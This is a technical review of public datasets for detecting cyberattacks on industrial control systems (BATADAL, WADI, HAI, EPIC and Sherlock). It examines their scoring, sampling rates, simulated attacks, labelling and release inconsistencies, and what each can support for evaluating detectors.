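Entrants had to report when each attack in the test file began and ended. The organisers then computed two scores. The first measures speed. For each attack $i$ it takes the time to detection, $TTD_i$, as a fraction of the attack's duration, $\Delta t_i$, and averages over all $n$ attacks:

$$S_{TTD} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{TTD_i}{\Delta t_i}$$

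If a detector never notices an attack while it is going on, the fraction for that attack is 1. The second score is the average of recall and the true negative rate, which is the share of normal hours without an alarm:

$$S_{CLF} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FN} + \frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right)$$

The final score $S$ is the average of the two. A detector that never raises an alarm gets 0.25, because it classifies every normal hour correctly but detects no attacks. A detector that always raises an alarm gets 0.75. Taormina and colleagues knew this and defended it by arguing that missing an attack is worse than raising a false alarm.

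Seven teams took part and presented their work in Sacramento in May 2017. The published counts are enough to calculate precision and F1, although the organisers did not rank the teams by either. The table lists each team by its lead author's name, or by both names if the team had two members.

| Team | Attacks found | Score $S$ | Recall | Hours of false alarm | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
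| Housh and Ohar | 7 | 0.970 | 95% | 5 | 99% | 97% |
| Abokifa | 7 | 0.949 | 92% | 69 | 84% | 88% |
| Giacomoni | 7 | 0.927 | 84% | 5 | 99% | 91% |
| Brentan | 6 | 0.894 | 89% | 45 | 89% | 89% |
| Chandy | 7 | 0.802 | 86% | 541 | 39% | 54% |
| Pasha | 7 | 0.773 | 33% | 14 | 91% | 48% |
| Aghashahi | 3 | 0.534 | 40% | 195 | 45% | 42% |
| (alarm at all times) | 7 | 0.750 | 100% | 1,682 | 19% | 33% |

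Housh and Ohar won clearly, but they had help that no utility could count on. Their method estimated the town's water demand, ran EPANET with those estimates, and looked for differences between the simulated and reported readings. The organisers had given all entrants the C-Town model file used to generate the data, so the winners were comparing the data with output from the same model. The organisers withheld the water demand, but demand in C-Town is regular and therefore fairly easy to estimate. Taormina and colleagues point out that a real utility has uncertain pipe roughness and pump performance and less predictable customers, and may have no reliable model.

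Aghashahi's team entered the competition's only purely supervised classifier, which came last and scored lower than a permanent alarm would have. One entry can't show that supervised methods fail in general, but this one had only seven partly labelled attacks to learn from, and the organisers doubt that such methods suit a dataset with so few.

I would not put much weight on the order in the middle of the table.

 

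Chandy's team ranked above Pasha's even though its detector raised 541 hours of false alarms over three months, more than six hours a day, compared with 14 hours for Pasha's. Many operators would surely prefer Pasha's detector, which found all seven attacks, most of them early, but stopped signalling while they were still under way, which lowered its recall.

The ranking of the top four teams is also less certain than it appears from their scores. Brentan's team detected six attacks within the first hour but missed the last one. Without that attack, its score would have been 0.983 instead of 0.894, a difference of 0.089, which is larger than the 0.076 gap between first and fourth place.

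Lin and colleagues set BATADAL as an assignment at Delft University of Technology in 2018 and scored 51 student groups by the competition's formula. The best group reached 0.924, which would have put it fourth in the competition, just behind Giacomoni's team.

### One reading a second, one reading an hour

By the tank equation, two successive readings of a tank's level give only the net flow between them, so they miss a rise that is followed by an equal fall. For example, suppose a tank with an area of 2 square metres stands at 600 mm at 10:00. At 10:05 an attacker forces the inlet valve open for 12 minutes, and inflow exceeds outflow by 5 cubic metres an hour. The level rises by 500 mm to 1,100 mm, above its usual maximum of 800 mm. The pump removes the surplus over the next half hour, and by 10:47 the level is back at 600 mm, where it stays until 11:00.

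With a reading every second, as in WADI, this attack produces 720 rows, followed by 1,800 rows of recovery. Hourly sampling, as in BATADAL, records 600 mm at both 10:00 and 11:00, so no detector could find the attack in those readings.

Hourly readings would also miss most of WADI's real attacks. The 15 attacks last 2.8 hours in total, so on average fewer than three would coincide with a reading. After-effects might make a few more detectable.

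Hourly readings can also miss rapid changes. BATADAL's attack 13 made two pumps switch on and off continuously. A pump that was on at 10:00 and changed state every 15 minutes would be on again at 11:00, so the hourly data would show it running without a break. In attack 13 the attacker also falsified the pumps' recorded status, so that column would not have revealed the switching at any sampling rate. Hourly sampling also limits what the speed scores measure. A team that found an attack "immediately" flagged it in the first hourly row, which at a real utility could arrive up to an hour after the attack began.

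Slow attacks are easier to detect in hourly data than in data with one reading a second. In attack 5, a pump ran at 90% of its normal speed for 60 hours, and the level in one of the tanks sank. Suppose a tank loses 10 mm an hour compared with a normal day. After 60 hourly readings, its level is 600 mm too low, which is hard to overlook. With one reading a second, the loss is 0.003 mm per row, and a detector that processes 100 seconds at a time, like that of Kim and colleagues, would have to detect a change of less than 0.3 mm.

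Data recorded every second can be thinned to hourly readings, but the seconds missing from an hourly recording can't be recovered, so this isn't really an argument for hourly data. Kravchik and Shabtai, for example, kept only every tenth second of WADI. WADI's limitation for slow attacks is its short duration. Its attack period lasted 48 hours, and ten of BATADAL's 14 attacks each lasted longer. At one reading an hour, WADI's 2019 normal file would have 218 rows, compared with 8,761 in BATADAL's year of data.

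A dataset's row count is a poor measure of how much a detector can learn from it. WADI's normal file has about 90 times as many rows as BATADAL's, but tank readings change little from one second to the next. Tantawy suggests that a week of normal operation, recorded once a second, could be cut to a few hours of data without real loss.

### A year without seasons

BATADAL's year of normal data does not make up for the shortness of WADI and SWaT, because it lacks the changes that a real year brings. Taormina and colleagues describe water consumption in C-Town as fairly regular throughout the year and consistent across all three files.

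Kravchik and Shabtai compared the distribution of each variable's values in the training data with that in the test data, using the area between the two cumulative curves. For 42 of BATADAL's 43 variables, the distributions were nearly the same. In SWaT, many differed greatly, although the whole recording took only eleven days, and in WADI they discarded twelve variables as unstable. BATADAL is long enough to test whether a detector copes with change over time, but its data changes too little for such a test. A detector can therefore run on it for months with few false alarms and still fail at a real plant within a week.

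The simulation also ends the effects of attacks too abruptly. Attack 12 made a tank overflow for 100 hours. Kravchik and Shabtai plotted the tank's level and found that it returned to its regular cycle as soon as the attack ended, when it should have taken time to drain the excess water. They attributed this to a limitation of the simulation. As a result, BATADAL's labels match the physical effects far more closely than SWaT's do.

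The version of EPANET used for BATADAL is demand-driven, so it assumes that customers receive the water they ask for even when the pressure is too low to deliver it. Taormina and colleagues list this among the competition's limits and would like to see attacks that cause low pressure or spoil the water. WADI does cover loss of supply, since its attacks were meant to cut off the consumer tanks. But it has only six of these tanks, in a laboratory, and Tantawy doubts that methods developed on such small systems will carry over to plants with thousands of sensors, a scale that is cheaper to reach in simulation.

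### Too few attacks of each kind

Wolsing considers both datasets "nearly useless" for measuring how well a detector recognises a particular class of attack, because they contain few attacks and no repetitions. The same reasoning applies to SWaT, and WADI has fewer than half as many attacks.

The judgement needs a small correction for BATADAL, because Taormina and colleagues describe six of its 14 attacks as similar to an earlier one. For instance, three attacks slowed the same pump, and two made the same tank overflow. Most of the six differ from the earlier attack in several ways at once, such as the duration and how much the attacker concealed. Attacks 10 and 11 come closest to a true repetition. Each switched on the same pump for 31 hours without concealment, with 39 hours between them. At least six of the seven teams found both. Abokifa's team reported them as one long attack, and the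 gap accounts for more than half of its false alarms.

This still doesn't make the dataset suitable for Wolsing's purpose. Even with three identical runs, the estimated detection rate for a detector that catches half of such attacks would have a standard error of 29 percentage points. The competition also tested detectors mostly on new kinds of attack. It never tested whether a detector trained on one run would recognise the next, because the six near-repetitions are all in the same file as their originals.

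But neither dataset was meant to measure detection rates for single classes. SUTD's *BATtle of Attack Detection Algorithms (BATADAL)* page says the competition aimed to compare algorithms on equal terms. For this, all entrants need the same unseen attacks, and variety is more useful than repetition. The competition separated the strong entries from the weak ones, but not the strong ones from each other. WADI gave researchers a second physical plant on which to test methods developed for SWaT. Wolsing's own experiments use both datasets.

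Repeating an attack on WADI takes plant time, as it does on SWaT, whereas repeating one in a simulation takes only computing time. Taormina and colleagues released their attack simulator publicly. They warn that different attacks would probably have produced different results, and recommend testing detectors on many randomly generated scenarios that vary the water demand, initial tank levels and sequence of attacks. However, the benchmark is still the 14 attacks from the competition.

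## HAI: a boiler, a turbine and a water system joined by a power simulator

HAI combines real equipment, as in SWaT and WADI, with a simulation, as in BATADAL. The name stands for HIL-based Augmented ICS. HIL means hardware-in-the-loop, a set-up that connects real devices to a simulated part of the process. The Affiliated Institute of ETRI in Daejeon, South Korea, built the testbed and wrote software that runs normal operation and attacks on a schedule.

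### Real machines, simulated electricity

The institute started in 2017 with three separate laboratory testbeds: an Emerson boiler, a GE turbine and a FESTO water-treatment system. In 2018 it joined them through a simulator, according to the team's documentation, icsdataset's *HAI (HIL-based Augmented ICS) Security Dataset*.

The boiler, turbine and water system are modest physical machines, run by physical controllers from Emerson, GE and Siemens. The boiler transfers heat from water to water at low pressure and moderate temperature. The turbine is a rotor kit, a motor-driven shaft that behaves like a larger rotating machine. The water system pumps water to an upper reservoir and releases it into a lower one.

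Power generation exists only in the simulator, which models a steam-turbine power station and a pumped-storage plant, which stores energy by pumping water uphill and recovers it by letting the water run back down. The steam-turbine model keeps the real boiler and rotor in step with the speed of a virtual turbine. The pumped-storage model operates the pump and valve of the real water system. No steam passes from the boiler to the turbine, so the steam-turbine model links them.

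Yun (2021), one of the dataset's makers, explained in a talk that the simulator was meant to increase the correlation between signals, not to give precise simulation results. This was a sensible aim, because a disturbance in one part of a real plant shows up in others, which would not happen with three unconnected machines. But a detector that learns how the boiler and turbine readings move together has partly learned equations that the institute chose, and a real power station may behave differently.

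Users of the data sometimes overlook how it was made. *Neuromorphic Continual Learning for Sequential Deployment of Nuclear Plant Monitoring Systems* (2026) calls HAI a nuclear security benchmark, although the testbed has no reactor, real or simulated.

### Attacks on the three values of a control loop

The tank in the first example had a valve that was either open or closed. Many industrial controllers adjust their equipment continuously instead, using three values. The set point ($SP$) is the target, such as a water level of 500 mm. The measured value ($PV$, for process value) is the sensor reading, and the control output ($CO$) is the command to the actuator, such as how far to open a valve. Shin, Lee and colleagues, in the slides for their presentation of the first release, give the usual control formula:

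$$e(t) = PV(t) - SP(t) \qquad CO(t) = P\,e(t) + I\int e(t)\,dt + D\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}$$

The output depends on the current error $e$, the error accumulated so far and how fast the error is changing. The constants $P$, $I$ and $D$ set the weight of each.

HAI's first attacks targeted five such loops: pressure, flow and level in the boiler, speed in the turbine, and level in the water system. Some changed the set point, so the controller steered towards the wrong target. Others forced the control output directly. Either kind could also hide from the operators how the measured value reacted.

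These attacks leave different evidence. Suppose an attacker raises the target level from 500 to 600 mm and hides the change. The controller opens the valve further and the level rises to 600 mm, as the formula requires. The displayed target is still 500 mm, so a detector could notice that the level has moved away from it for no apparent reason. If the attack also hides the measured level, the detector can no longer see this mismatch and has to rely on the valve position and on whatever else the water affects.

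When an attacker forces the control output, the valve stops following the formula. Tantawy regards a violation of the control algorithm as a strong sign of an attack, whereas data that fit the algorithm but break the physical model may point to an equipment fault.

Shin and colleagues list 14 basic attacks, of which eight change a set point, four force a control output, and two change both together. Four of the set-point attacks and two of the control-output attacks include concealment. The team then combined the basic attacks into larger scenarios. Yun counts 19 single and 19 multiple attacks in the first release. Fourteen basic attacks can form up to 91 different pairs, so 19 combinations are a small sample of those possible.

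### Automatic runs, but few repetitions

SWaT's team labelled the rows by hand from a written log. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Implementation of Programmable CPS Testbed for Anomaly Detection*, argue that collecting many scenarios over long periods is hard for individuals and can lead to mistakes, so they automated the work. HAI's software starts each attack at a scheduled time, detects which values have been forcibly changed, and writes the labels from that. This prevents mistakes like the wrong entries in WADI's timetable.

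Software also takes the operator's place during normal operation. Five times a day, after a random delay, it checks that the controllers have settled and then sends new set points within the operating range. At that rate, the first release's 177 hours of training data would include about 37 of these changes. Because the changes are part of normal operation, a detector trained on this data can't treat every new set point as an attack.

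All this makes scenarios easy to repeat. According to Yun's comparison of the releases, the 2020 release has no repeated attacks, although the abstract of *HAI 1.0* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2020) suggests otherwise by mentioning "repeatedly running a large number of benign and malicious scenarios". The 2021 release has some repeated attacks, but Yun doesn't give the number of repetitions or say how the runs differed.

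There can't have been many runs of each basic attack in HAI. The 2021 release has 50 attacks, of which 25 are single attacks. If those 25 were spread evenly over the 14 basic attacks, each would have run fewer than two times on average. With two runs, the estimated detection rate for a detector that catches half of such attacks has a standard error of 35 percentage points. That is better than the 50 points for SWaT, but still too imprecise to be useful. A few attacks may have had many more runs than others, and detection rates for those would be worth calculating.

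Repeating an attack makes it possible to train a supervised detector on one run and test it on another. *Neuromorphic Continual Learning* instead cuts the attacks in the 2021 release into short windows and splits the windows 80/20 between training and testing, so parts of the same attack can end up in both sets. It also takes its normal windows from the training files and its attack windows from the test files, so a classifier could score well partly by telling the recordings apart.

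### Releases that share a name

The team published version 1.0 in February 2020 and a corrected version that summer. Later releases added equipment readings and attacks. The release number gives the year and month. The figures below come from icsdataset.

| Release | Variables | Training data | Test data | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20.07 (corrected version 1.0) | 59 | 177 hours in 2 files | 123 hours in 2 files | 38 |
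| 21.03 | 78 | 352 hours in 3 files | 112 hours in 5 files | 50 |
| 22.04 | 86 | 279 hours in 6 files | 100 hours in 4 files | 58 |

Two of the figures for 21.03 are doubtful. Wolsing and *Neuromorphic Continual Learning* both count 79 variables, and the training time is almost certainly too long. *Neuromorphic Continual Learning* reports 921,603 training rows at one row a second:

$$\frac{921{,}603}{3600} \approx 256 \text{ hours}$$

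The 352-hour figure is exactly four days longer than 256 hours, which looks like an error in a date. Yun's figure of 11 days also fits 256 hours, not 352. So the training data grew between versions 21.03 and 22.04, although the table suggests they shrank.

Descriptions of the first version also disagree. Conti and colleagues found seven days of normal operation and 34 attacks in the public files, while Shin and colleagues report ten days and 38 attacks in their slides. Conti and colleagues noted that the sources on the dataset differed, and it was still changing when they wrote.

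*System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* (2026) uses HAI data that match no row of the table. It reports 86 variables, 249 hours of training data in four segments, 79 hours of test data in two, and 50 attacks. The number of variables matches 22.04 and the number of attacks matches 21.03, but no four training files of 22.04 add up to 249 hours, and no two of its test files add up to 79. The data probably come from a later release, which the paper's description of its datasets does not name. Anyone comparing a new detector with the one in this paper would first have to work out which HAI release the paper used.

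### Why scores from different releases are not comparable

Different studies use different releases of HAI. *Anomaly Detection for Real-World Cyber-Physical Security using Quantum Hybrid Support Vector Machines* (2024) still used 20.07, and *Neuromorphic Continual Learning* used 21.03 four years after 22.04 came out. Results from different releases are not directly comparable, because the releases differ in almost everything that affects a score.

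For 21.03 the team also changed the plant itself, coupling the simulator more tightly to the machines so that attacks would have clearer effects, which should make them easier to detect. The attacks in 22.04 are more sophisticated and, by icsdataset's estimate, about four times as hard to detect as those in 21.03. This estimate compares only the baseline detectors' scores in two contests the team held, HAICon 2020 and HAICon 2021, so it may partly reflect differences between the baselines. Still, a detector with a modest score on 22.04 could easily be better than one with a high score on 21.03.

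The labels may also mean different things from version to version. In version 1.0 they marked when the software was forcing a value. Shin and colleagues announced that the next dataset would also label the period afterwards when the process is still disturbed. An alarm that lasts until the process settles would then count as correct throughout, whereas under the old rule its last part counts as false, as it does on SWaT.

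A detector's precision also depends on the share of attack points in the test data, which ranges from 1.4% to 2.9% across the five test files of 21.03. The tank detector from the first example found 60% of attack points and raised false alarms in 2.2% of normal ones. With those rates, its precision would be 28% at the lower share and 45% at the higher. It would be 53% at the 4.0% share in the data used by *System-aware contextual digital twin*, and 79% at SWaT's 12%.

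Those shares also mean that the 50 attacks in 21.03 averaged only two to four minutes. *Detect First, Explain Later* (2026) describes HAI's attacks as persistent deviations within specific subsystems, but they are short compared with SWaT's longest attack, which lasted 9.5 hours.

Two papers that use the same release can still differ in their training data and metrics. Wolsing trained on the first file of 21.03, whose 216,001 rows are less than a quarter of the training data. icsdataset strongly recommends its own metric, eTaPR, which accounts for the time structure of attacks, but eTaPR scores can't be compared with ordinary F1 scores. A fair comparison needs the same release, training files and metric, which usually means rerunning the older detector.

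### What the separate recordings allow

HAI's files are separate, continuous recordings. This is an advantage over SWaT's single attack file, which researchers have to split if they want to set an alarm threshold on some labelled data and score the detector on the rest.

Researchers using HAI 21.03 could set the threshold on the second test file, which has 20 attacks, and score the detector on the other four, which have 30 between them. This split would not divide any attack or separate neighbouring seconds, which are often nearly identical. They could also report a result for each file to show how much performance varies, because a single average can hide a failure on one file.

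The training files are useful in the same way. A team could train an anomaly detector on five of the six files in 22.04, count its false alarms on the sixth, and repeat this until each file has been left out once. This would show whether the detector still recognises normal operation when the same plant starts from different conditions and goes through different set-point changes. A single continuous recording can only be split into consecutive pieces, each starting from the state where the previous one ended.

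These benefits depend on keeping the files apart. Wolsing joins the five test files into one, which gives an overall score but creates four points where the plant appears to jump from one state to another. HAICon 2020 based its public ranking on 30% of the test data and its final ranking on all of it, so the final result included data on which teams had already received feedback. Basing the final ranking on whole files not used in the public ranking would have been a cleaner test.

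Separate recordings can show how a detector performs as a plant ages only if they are made far enough apart. The HAI releases span several years, but the team changed the simulator and added variables between them. If a detector trained on 20.07 fails on 22.04, these changes are at least as likely a cause as wear.

### One laboratory and mostly process data

HAI gave researchers a physical installation independent of iTrust, so they can test a detector developed on SWaT against equipment and attacks chosen by another team. It is still a single laboratory installation with fewer than 90 variables, so Tantawy's doubts about small systems apply to it too. Tantawy adds that the correlations in a real plant's data differ from those in a testbed's.

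The documented releases also contain only process data. A gateway collects readings from the different manufacturers' control systems, and the files contain these readings but not the messages that carried them.

The institute knew about this gap by 2020. In *Expansion of ICS Testbed for Security Validation based on MITRE ATT&CK Techniques*, Choi, Choi and colleagues (2020) complained that earlier testbeds and datasets covered only one area, such as the network or the physical process, and said that they were developing broader ones. In 2022, Tantawy still described adding network data and host data (records from the computers and controllers) to HAI as a proposed expansion. The documentation up to version 22.04 lists no companion dataset of either kind, but it predates the data used by *System-aware contextual digital twin*.

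Data from inside the controllers would be especially valuable for HAI, because many of its attacks make the controller follow one set point while the operators see another. A record of both set points would expose the difference immediately.

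## EPIC and Sherlock: power grid data from a small testbed and from larger simulations

HAI's electricity is entirely simulated. EPIC (Electric Power and Intelligent Control), which iTrust built after SWaT and WADI, has real generators, solar panels and batteries, but it is very small. Sherlock, a dataset from 2025, has grids of realistic size, but all of their electricity is simulated.

Power grids need more frequent intervention than water systems. Bader, Sen and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehensively Analyzing the Impact of Cyberattacks on Power Grids*, explain that large amounts of electricity can't be stored efficiently, so production has to match demand at every moment. Operators and automatic equipment therefore keep starting generators, opening and closing circuit breakers, and taking lines out of service for repair. Each intervention changes the measurements, sometimes in the same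 way an attack would.

### A power grid in a laboratory

iTrust's *Electric Power and Intelligent Control (EPIC)* page says that the testbed opened in May 2017 and has four stages: generation, transmission, a microgrid and a "smart home". The ratings come from Ahmed and Kandasamy (2021), in *A Comprehensive Dataset from a Smart Grid Testbed*. Two 10 kVA generators produce the power, with electric motors in place of turbines. The microgrid adds 34 kW of solar panels and an 18 kW battery system. The smart home is really a set of programmable loads that can draw up to 45 kVA. EPIC can also power SWaT and WADI, so researchers can study how an attack on a power supply affects the water plants that depend on it.

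Most of the process data come from intelligent electronic devices, which can also act as protective switches. Ahmed and Kandasamy list eleven across the four stages. The devices record voltage, current, frequency and several forms of power. Other columns give breaker positions and motor states.

Some of these columns depend on each other by definition. Real power $P$ does useful work, while reactive power $Q$ only moves back and forth between source and load. Apparent power $S$, which determines how much current the cables must carry, combines the two:

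$$S = \sqrt{P^2 + Q^2} \qquad \text{power factor} = \frac{P}{S}$$

A load with 8 kW of real power and 6 kvar of reactive power has an apparent power of 10 kVA and a power factor of 0.8. If someone falsified only the real-power reading, changing it to 5 kW, the apparent power calculated from the real and reactive readings would be 7.8 kVA instead of the recorded 10 kVA. A detector can learn this relationship from very little data because it holds in every state of the grid.

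EPIC also includes network data, making it one of the few public datasets to cover both the network traffic and the physical process of a power system. iTrust recorded the packets at the SCADA workstation, which requests data from the PLCs of all the stages. Messages between devices within a stage may never reach the workstation, so the recording probably misses some of the fast signals between protective devices.

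### Four hours of normal operation

iTrust's *Electric Power and Intelligent Control (EPIC)* page on the recordings lists eight scenarios of 30 minutes each:

| Scenario | Generators | Solar panels | Load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | two, being synchronised | off | none |
| 2 | two, being synchronised | off | 10 kW |
| 3 | two | off | 10 kW |
| 4 | two | on | 10 kW |
| 5 | two | on | 7 kW |
| 6 | three | off | 14 kW |
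| 7 | two | off | SWaT |
| 8 | two | off | SWaT and WADI |

Synchronising a generator means matching its frequency, voltage and phase angle (its position in the alternating cycle) to the grid's before connecting it. In the first two scenarios, the phase angle between the generators drifts until it is close enough to zero for the breaker to close.

None of the eight scenarios contains an attack. iTrust's list mentions none, and Lin and colleagues, two of whom worked at iTrust, describe all eight as normal operation. Confusion arises because Ahmed and Kandasamy, in the paper that introduced the dataset, write that they collected data "under normal and attack conditions" and describe two attacks between the scenarios. One attack delayed the synchronisation of the generators. The other stopped them from sharing the load equally, which overloaded one generator and would wear it out sooner.

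Those two attacks can't come from the half-hour recordings. The plot of the synchronisation attack covers 5,000 seconds, or 83 minutes, and the plot of the load-sharing attack covers about 80. (The first attack's effect is itself uncertain. The text speaks of a delay of several minutes, and the caption of more than an hour and a half.)

iTrust offers a separate EPIC dataset with attacks, recorded in January 2018 during its Blaq_0 hackathon. Teams attacked the testbed and scored points for achieving set aims. As with the SWaT exercises, the teams chose what to attack, and nobody planned any repetitions. By the end of August 2019, iTrust had counted 81 downloads of Blaq_0 and 147 of the eight normal scenarios.

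*Sherlock* (Wagner, Bader et al., 2025) describes EPIC's attacks as limited to malicious reconfigurations of devices. That may fairly describe the hackathon or the two attacks in the EPIC paper, but it doesn't apply to the main release, whose eight scenarios contain no attacks and can only be used to measure false alarms. A study that reports recall "on EPIC" therefore has to state where its attacks came from.

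#### Making attacks out of normal data

Ahmed and Kandasamy could not run attacks that might damage the equipment or hurt people, but they did not consider the lack of attacks a serious obstacle. They argued that with enough normal data, it is "not hard" to create abnormal data by altering the recorded values.

Altering recorded readings to imitate an attack works for some attacks and fails for others. For example, suppose two generators share a 10 kW load equally, with no losses. To imitate the load-sharing attack, a researcher changes one generator's reading from 5 to 7 kW. The generators now seem to produce 12 kW for a 10 kW load, so any detector that has learned to compare generation with load will raise an alarm. In a real attack, the second generator's output would fall to 3 kW as the first one's rose, and the total would still match the load. The altered recording is therefore much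 easier to classify than the real attack.

Altering the data is more defensible if the attack falsifies a reading that no controller uses, because nothing else in the plant would have reacted to the false reading.

#### What the eight scenarios are good for

Some pairs of scenarios differ in one respect. Scenarios 3 and 4 have the same generators and the same load, but in scenario 4 the solar panels are on. If the panels supply 4 kW, each generator has to produce only 3 kW instead of 5. A team could train an anomaly detector on scenario 3 and count its alarms on scenario 4, all of which would be false. Few datasets allow such a direct test of how a detector reacts to a legitimate change in the plant.

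The test would be small because iTrust published only one 30-minute recording of each configuration, which covers little of the variation within that configuration. Solar output also depends on the weather, and a recording that short might be made entirely in sun or entirely under cloud.

### Simulating the grid and its network together

Sherlock's data come from Wattson, an open-source program that Bader and colleagues wrote to study attacks on power grids. Wattson is a co-simulator, meaning it runs a model of the electrical grid alongside a copy of the communication network, and each affects the other.

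Load profiles set how much power each consumer draws, and a solver uses them to calculate the voltages and currents throughout the grid. Remote terminal units (RTUs), which report field measurements and carry out commands, send the results to a control centre. If the control centre orders an RTU to open a breaker, the solver recalculates the voltages and currents, and the RTUs report the new values in their next measurements.

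Wattson emulates the network half, so real programs exchange real packets between virtual devices. Many earlier co-simulators instead jump from one calculated event to the next. That is fast, but researchers must first model every program involved, including malware whose behaviour they may not know in advance, which Wattson avoids by running the actual software. Bader and colleagues checked Wattson's accuracy by reproducing an attack from a physical testbed. They also ran a reference grid far larger than EPIC, with 475 electrical and 239 communication components.

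#### Two grids to learn from and a third to test on

Wagner and colleagues used Wattson to record three scenarios:

| Scenario | RTUs | Attack-free training data | Test data with attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 32 | yes | yes |
| Semiurban | 72 | yes | yes |
| Rural | 60 | no | yes |

There are four types of attack. Some change the state of the grid through malicious commands, and others falsify the measurements it reports. Bader and colleagues had earlier found that attacks can be especially damaging when the attacker uses false measurements to hide their immediate effects.

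The network data, captured at several points, consist mainly of messages in IEC 60870-5-104, a protocol that European grid operators use. Wagner and colleagues also provide the devices' logs and the true state of the grid, so a researcher can compare what the control centre received with what was happening, which is often impossible with HAI.

The labels are also better than SWaT's because they distinguish attacks, recovery from attacks, benign events and normal operation. Researchers can therefore decide how to score an alarm raised while the grid is returning to normal after an attack.

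The Rural scenario has no training data because Wagner and colleagues want researchers to work on detectors that transfer to new grids. Such a detector has to run on a new grid without retraining. A model that has learned the usual current on each line of the Basic grid is useless here, since the Rural grid has different lines. It would need to learn something that holds in both. For example, the real power flowing into any junction equals the power flowing out. With outgoing power counted as negative, the flows $P_k$ on the lines that meet there add up to zero:

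$$\sum_k P_k = 0$$

Wolsing, who also helped create Sherlock, says one of the field's main problems is the lack of efforts to transfer methods between industrial domains. Transferring methods from one power grid to another is a modest start, but few public datasets allow even that.

However, without Rural training data, researchers cannot tell why a detector trained on the Basic grid does badly on the Rural one. The transfer may have failed, or the Rural attacks may be harder to detect. A second detector trained on normal Rural data would settle the question. Researchers can make this comparison in the Semiurban scenario by training one detector on the Basic grid and another on the Semiurban grid, then testing both on the same attacks.

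In the first release, from April 2025, one of the Rural test files had "train" in its name, so anyone who relied on the name could have trained an anomaly detector on attacks. The second version corrected the name.

### When legitimate switching looks like an attack

Two identical lines supply a village that draws 100 kW, so each carries 50 kW. When a technician has to repair one line, the control centre opens its breaker. The flow on that line drops to zero, and the flow on the other rises to 100 kW.

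If an intruder opens the same breaker, the measurements are the same, and the command sent over the network may be too. Sensors don't measure the difference, which is whether the person who gave the command was authorised to give it.

Water plants have a milder version of this problem. HAI's software changes the set points several times a day, but within a fixed range that a detector can learn from a few days of data. A grid with dozens of breakers has far too many configurations for a short recording to cover. An anomaly detector trained on that recording won't have seen most of them, and will probably raise an alarm when they occur.

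Wagner and colleagues tested five recently published detectors on the Basic scenario, the smallest of the three. Two gave no useful result. Of the other three, one found 7 of the 18 attacks with 10 false alarms, another found 16 with 33 false alarms, and the last found 15 with 94 false alarms.

Wagner and colleagues got even these results only after removing the measurements that legitimate switching and maintenance had changed. They could do this because they had created those events themselves and knew which changes were harmless. An operator can't filter the data this way, because they would already have to know that a change isn't an attack, which is what the detector is supposed to determine.

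A maintenance schedule would help a detector account for some planned changes, such as the drop in a line's flow when it is due for repair. But operators also switch lines without notice, for instance after a fault, and a single switching operation changes readings in many places. A log of commands from the control centre doesn't solve the problem either, because commands from an intruder who has taken over the control centre will appear as an operator's.

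The published figures therefore apply to a grid in which nobody legitimately switches anything. Alarms about breakers that the control centre has just opened on purpose are only a nuisance, unlike an alarm about a failing pump, which may be useful to a water utility. After enough nuisance alarms, people stop checking them.

#### How much the detector results can support

The detector that caught 16 of the 18 attacks is clearly preferable to the one that caught 15, because it raised about a third as many false alarms. The one extra detection doesn't show that it is better at catching attacks, since a standard 95% confidence interval for 16 out of 18 is about 67% to 97%.

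Wagner and colleagues list 17 attacks in one table and 18 in another, so the detection rate for 16 detected attacks could be 94% or 89%.

More important, the data have changed since the test. *Sherlock* (2026), the record of the dataset's third version, mentions corrected errors in the processed files of the Basic and Semiurban scenarios. These files translate the captured packets into a common format, so detectors don't have to read each industrial protocol separately. The record doesn't describe the errors, and they may not have affected the scores, but anyone comparing a new detector with the five from 2025 should rerun those five on the corrected files.

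### Sherlock's own realism

Wagner and colleagues criticise the narrow range of attacks in EPIC and present Sherlock as a source of realistic scenarios. Sherlock's grids are much larger than EPIC's and its attacks are more varied, but it lacks repetition, compresses time, and leaves out protective equipment.

Each test set comes from a single run of the simulation. This is less of a problem than in SWaT, because 18 attacks of four types would mean four or five of each if spread evenly. For a detector that catches half of the attacks of one type, the estimated detection rate would then have a standard error of about 24 percentage points. However, the attacks of each type still share one sequence of loads and switching operations. If an attack falls in a quiet period, we can't tell from the recording whether the detector would have caught it during a busy one.

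Repeating the runs would have been feasible. At 12 hours of recording each, 25 runs would take 12.5 days, and several computers could share the work. On SWaT, 25 runs of every attack would have occupied the only plant for more than two months.

The 12 hours also cover more than 12 hours of electricity use. Wagner and colleagues ran the load profiles at 14 times their natural speed:

$$12 \text{ hours} \times 14 = 168 \text{ hours} = 7 \text{ days}$$

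The recording therefore contains a whole week of demand, including the daily peaks and the weekend. Wattson's emulated network runs real programs at their ordinary speed, so without this acceleration a week of demand would have taken a week to record. However, the acceleration also makes demand change too quickly. A morning rise that takes seven hours in a real grid takes half an hour in Sherlock. A detector that learns how fast the load normally changes would set its limit about 14 times too high for a real grid, and might then miss attacks that change the load abruptly.

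The acceleration also makes the false alarms hard to interpret. Over 12 hours, 94 false alarms is almost eight an hour, which no control room would tolerate. If changes in demand caused them, however, they should be counted over the simulated week, which gives about 13 a day. If they came from something that runs at normal speed, such as message timing, the hourly rate is the right one. The distinction hardly matters for the detector with 10 false alarms, which averages fewer than one an hour even when they are counted over 12 hours.

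Sherlock also has no protective relays, which disconnect a line or transformer when the current or voltage becomes dangerous. Wattson's solver calculates only the steady state the grid settles into after a change, not the brief surges before it. Bader and colleagues acknowledge that these surges are particularly relevant to modelling protective equipment, but simulating them takes detailed knowledge of every component and a lot of computing power.

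The omission affects what an attack looks like in the data. Suppose a malicious command diverts 150 kW onto a line built for 100 kW. In a real grid, a relay would disconnect the line, its load would move to other lines, and these might overload in turn. If they did, the data would show a short overload followed by a spreading outage. In Sherlock, the line keeps carrying 150 kW until somebody changes something. A detector trained on this data might easily find the long overload but have had no training examples of the cascade, which a real operator most needs to know about.

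*Mind the Gap* (Tory, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) adds that a simulation only approximates physical noise and the workload of operators. It still gives Sherlock the best score of the five datasets it compares. The paper grades each dataset from 0 to 1 on how well it covers 94 attack techniques that network monitoring could in principle reveal, all associated with attacks on the energy sector or with groups that target it. Sherlock averaged 0.56, and SWaT and WADI each averaged 0.38.

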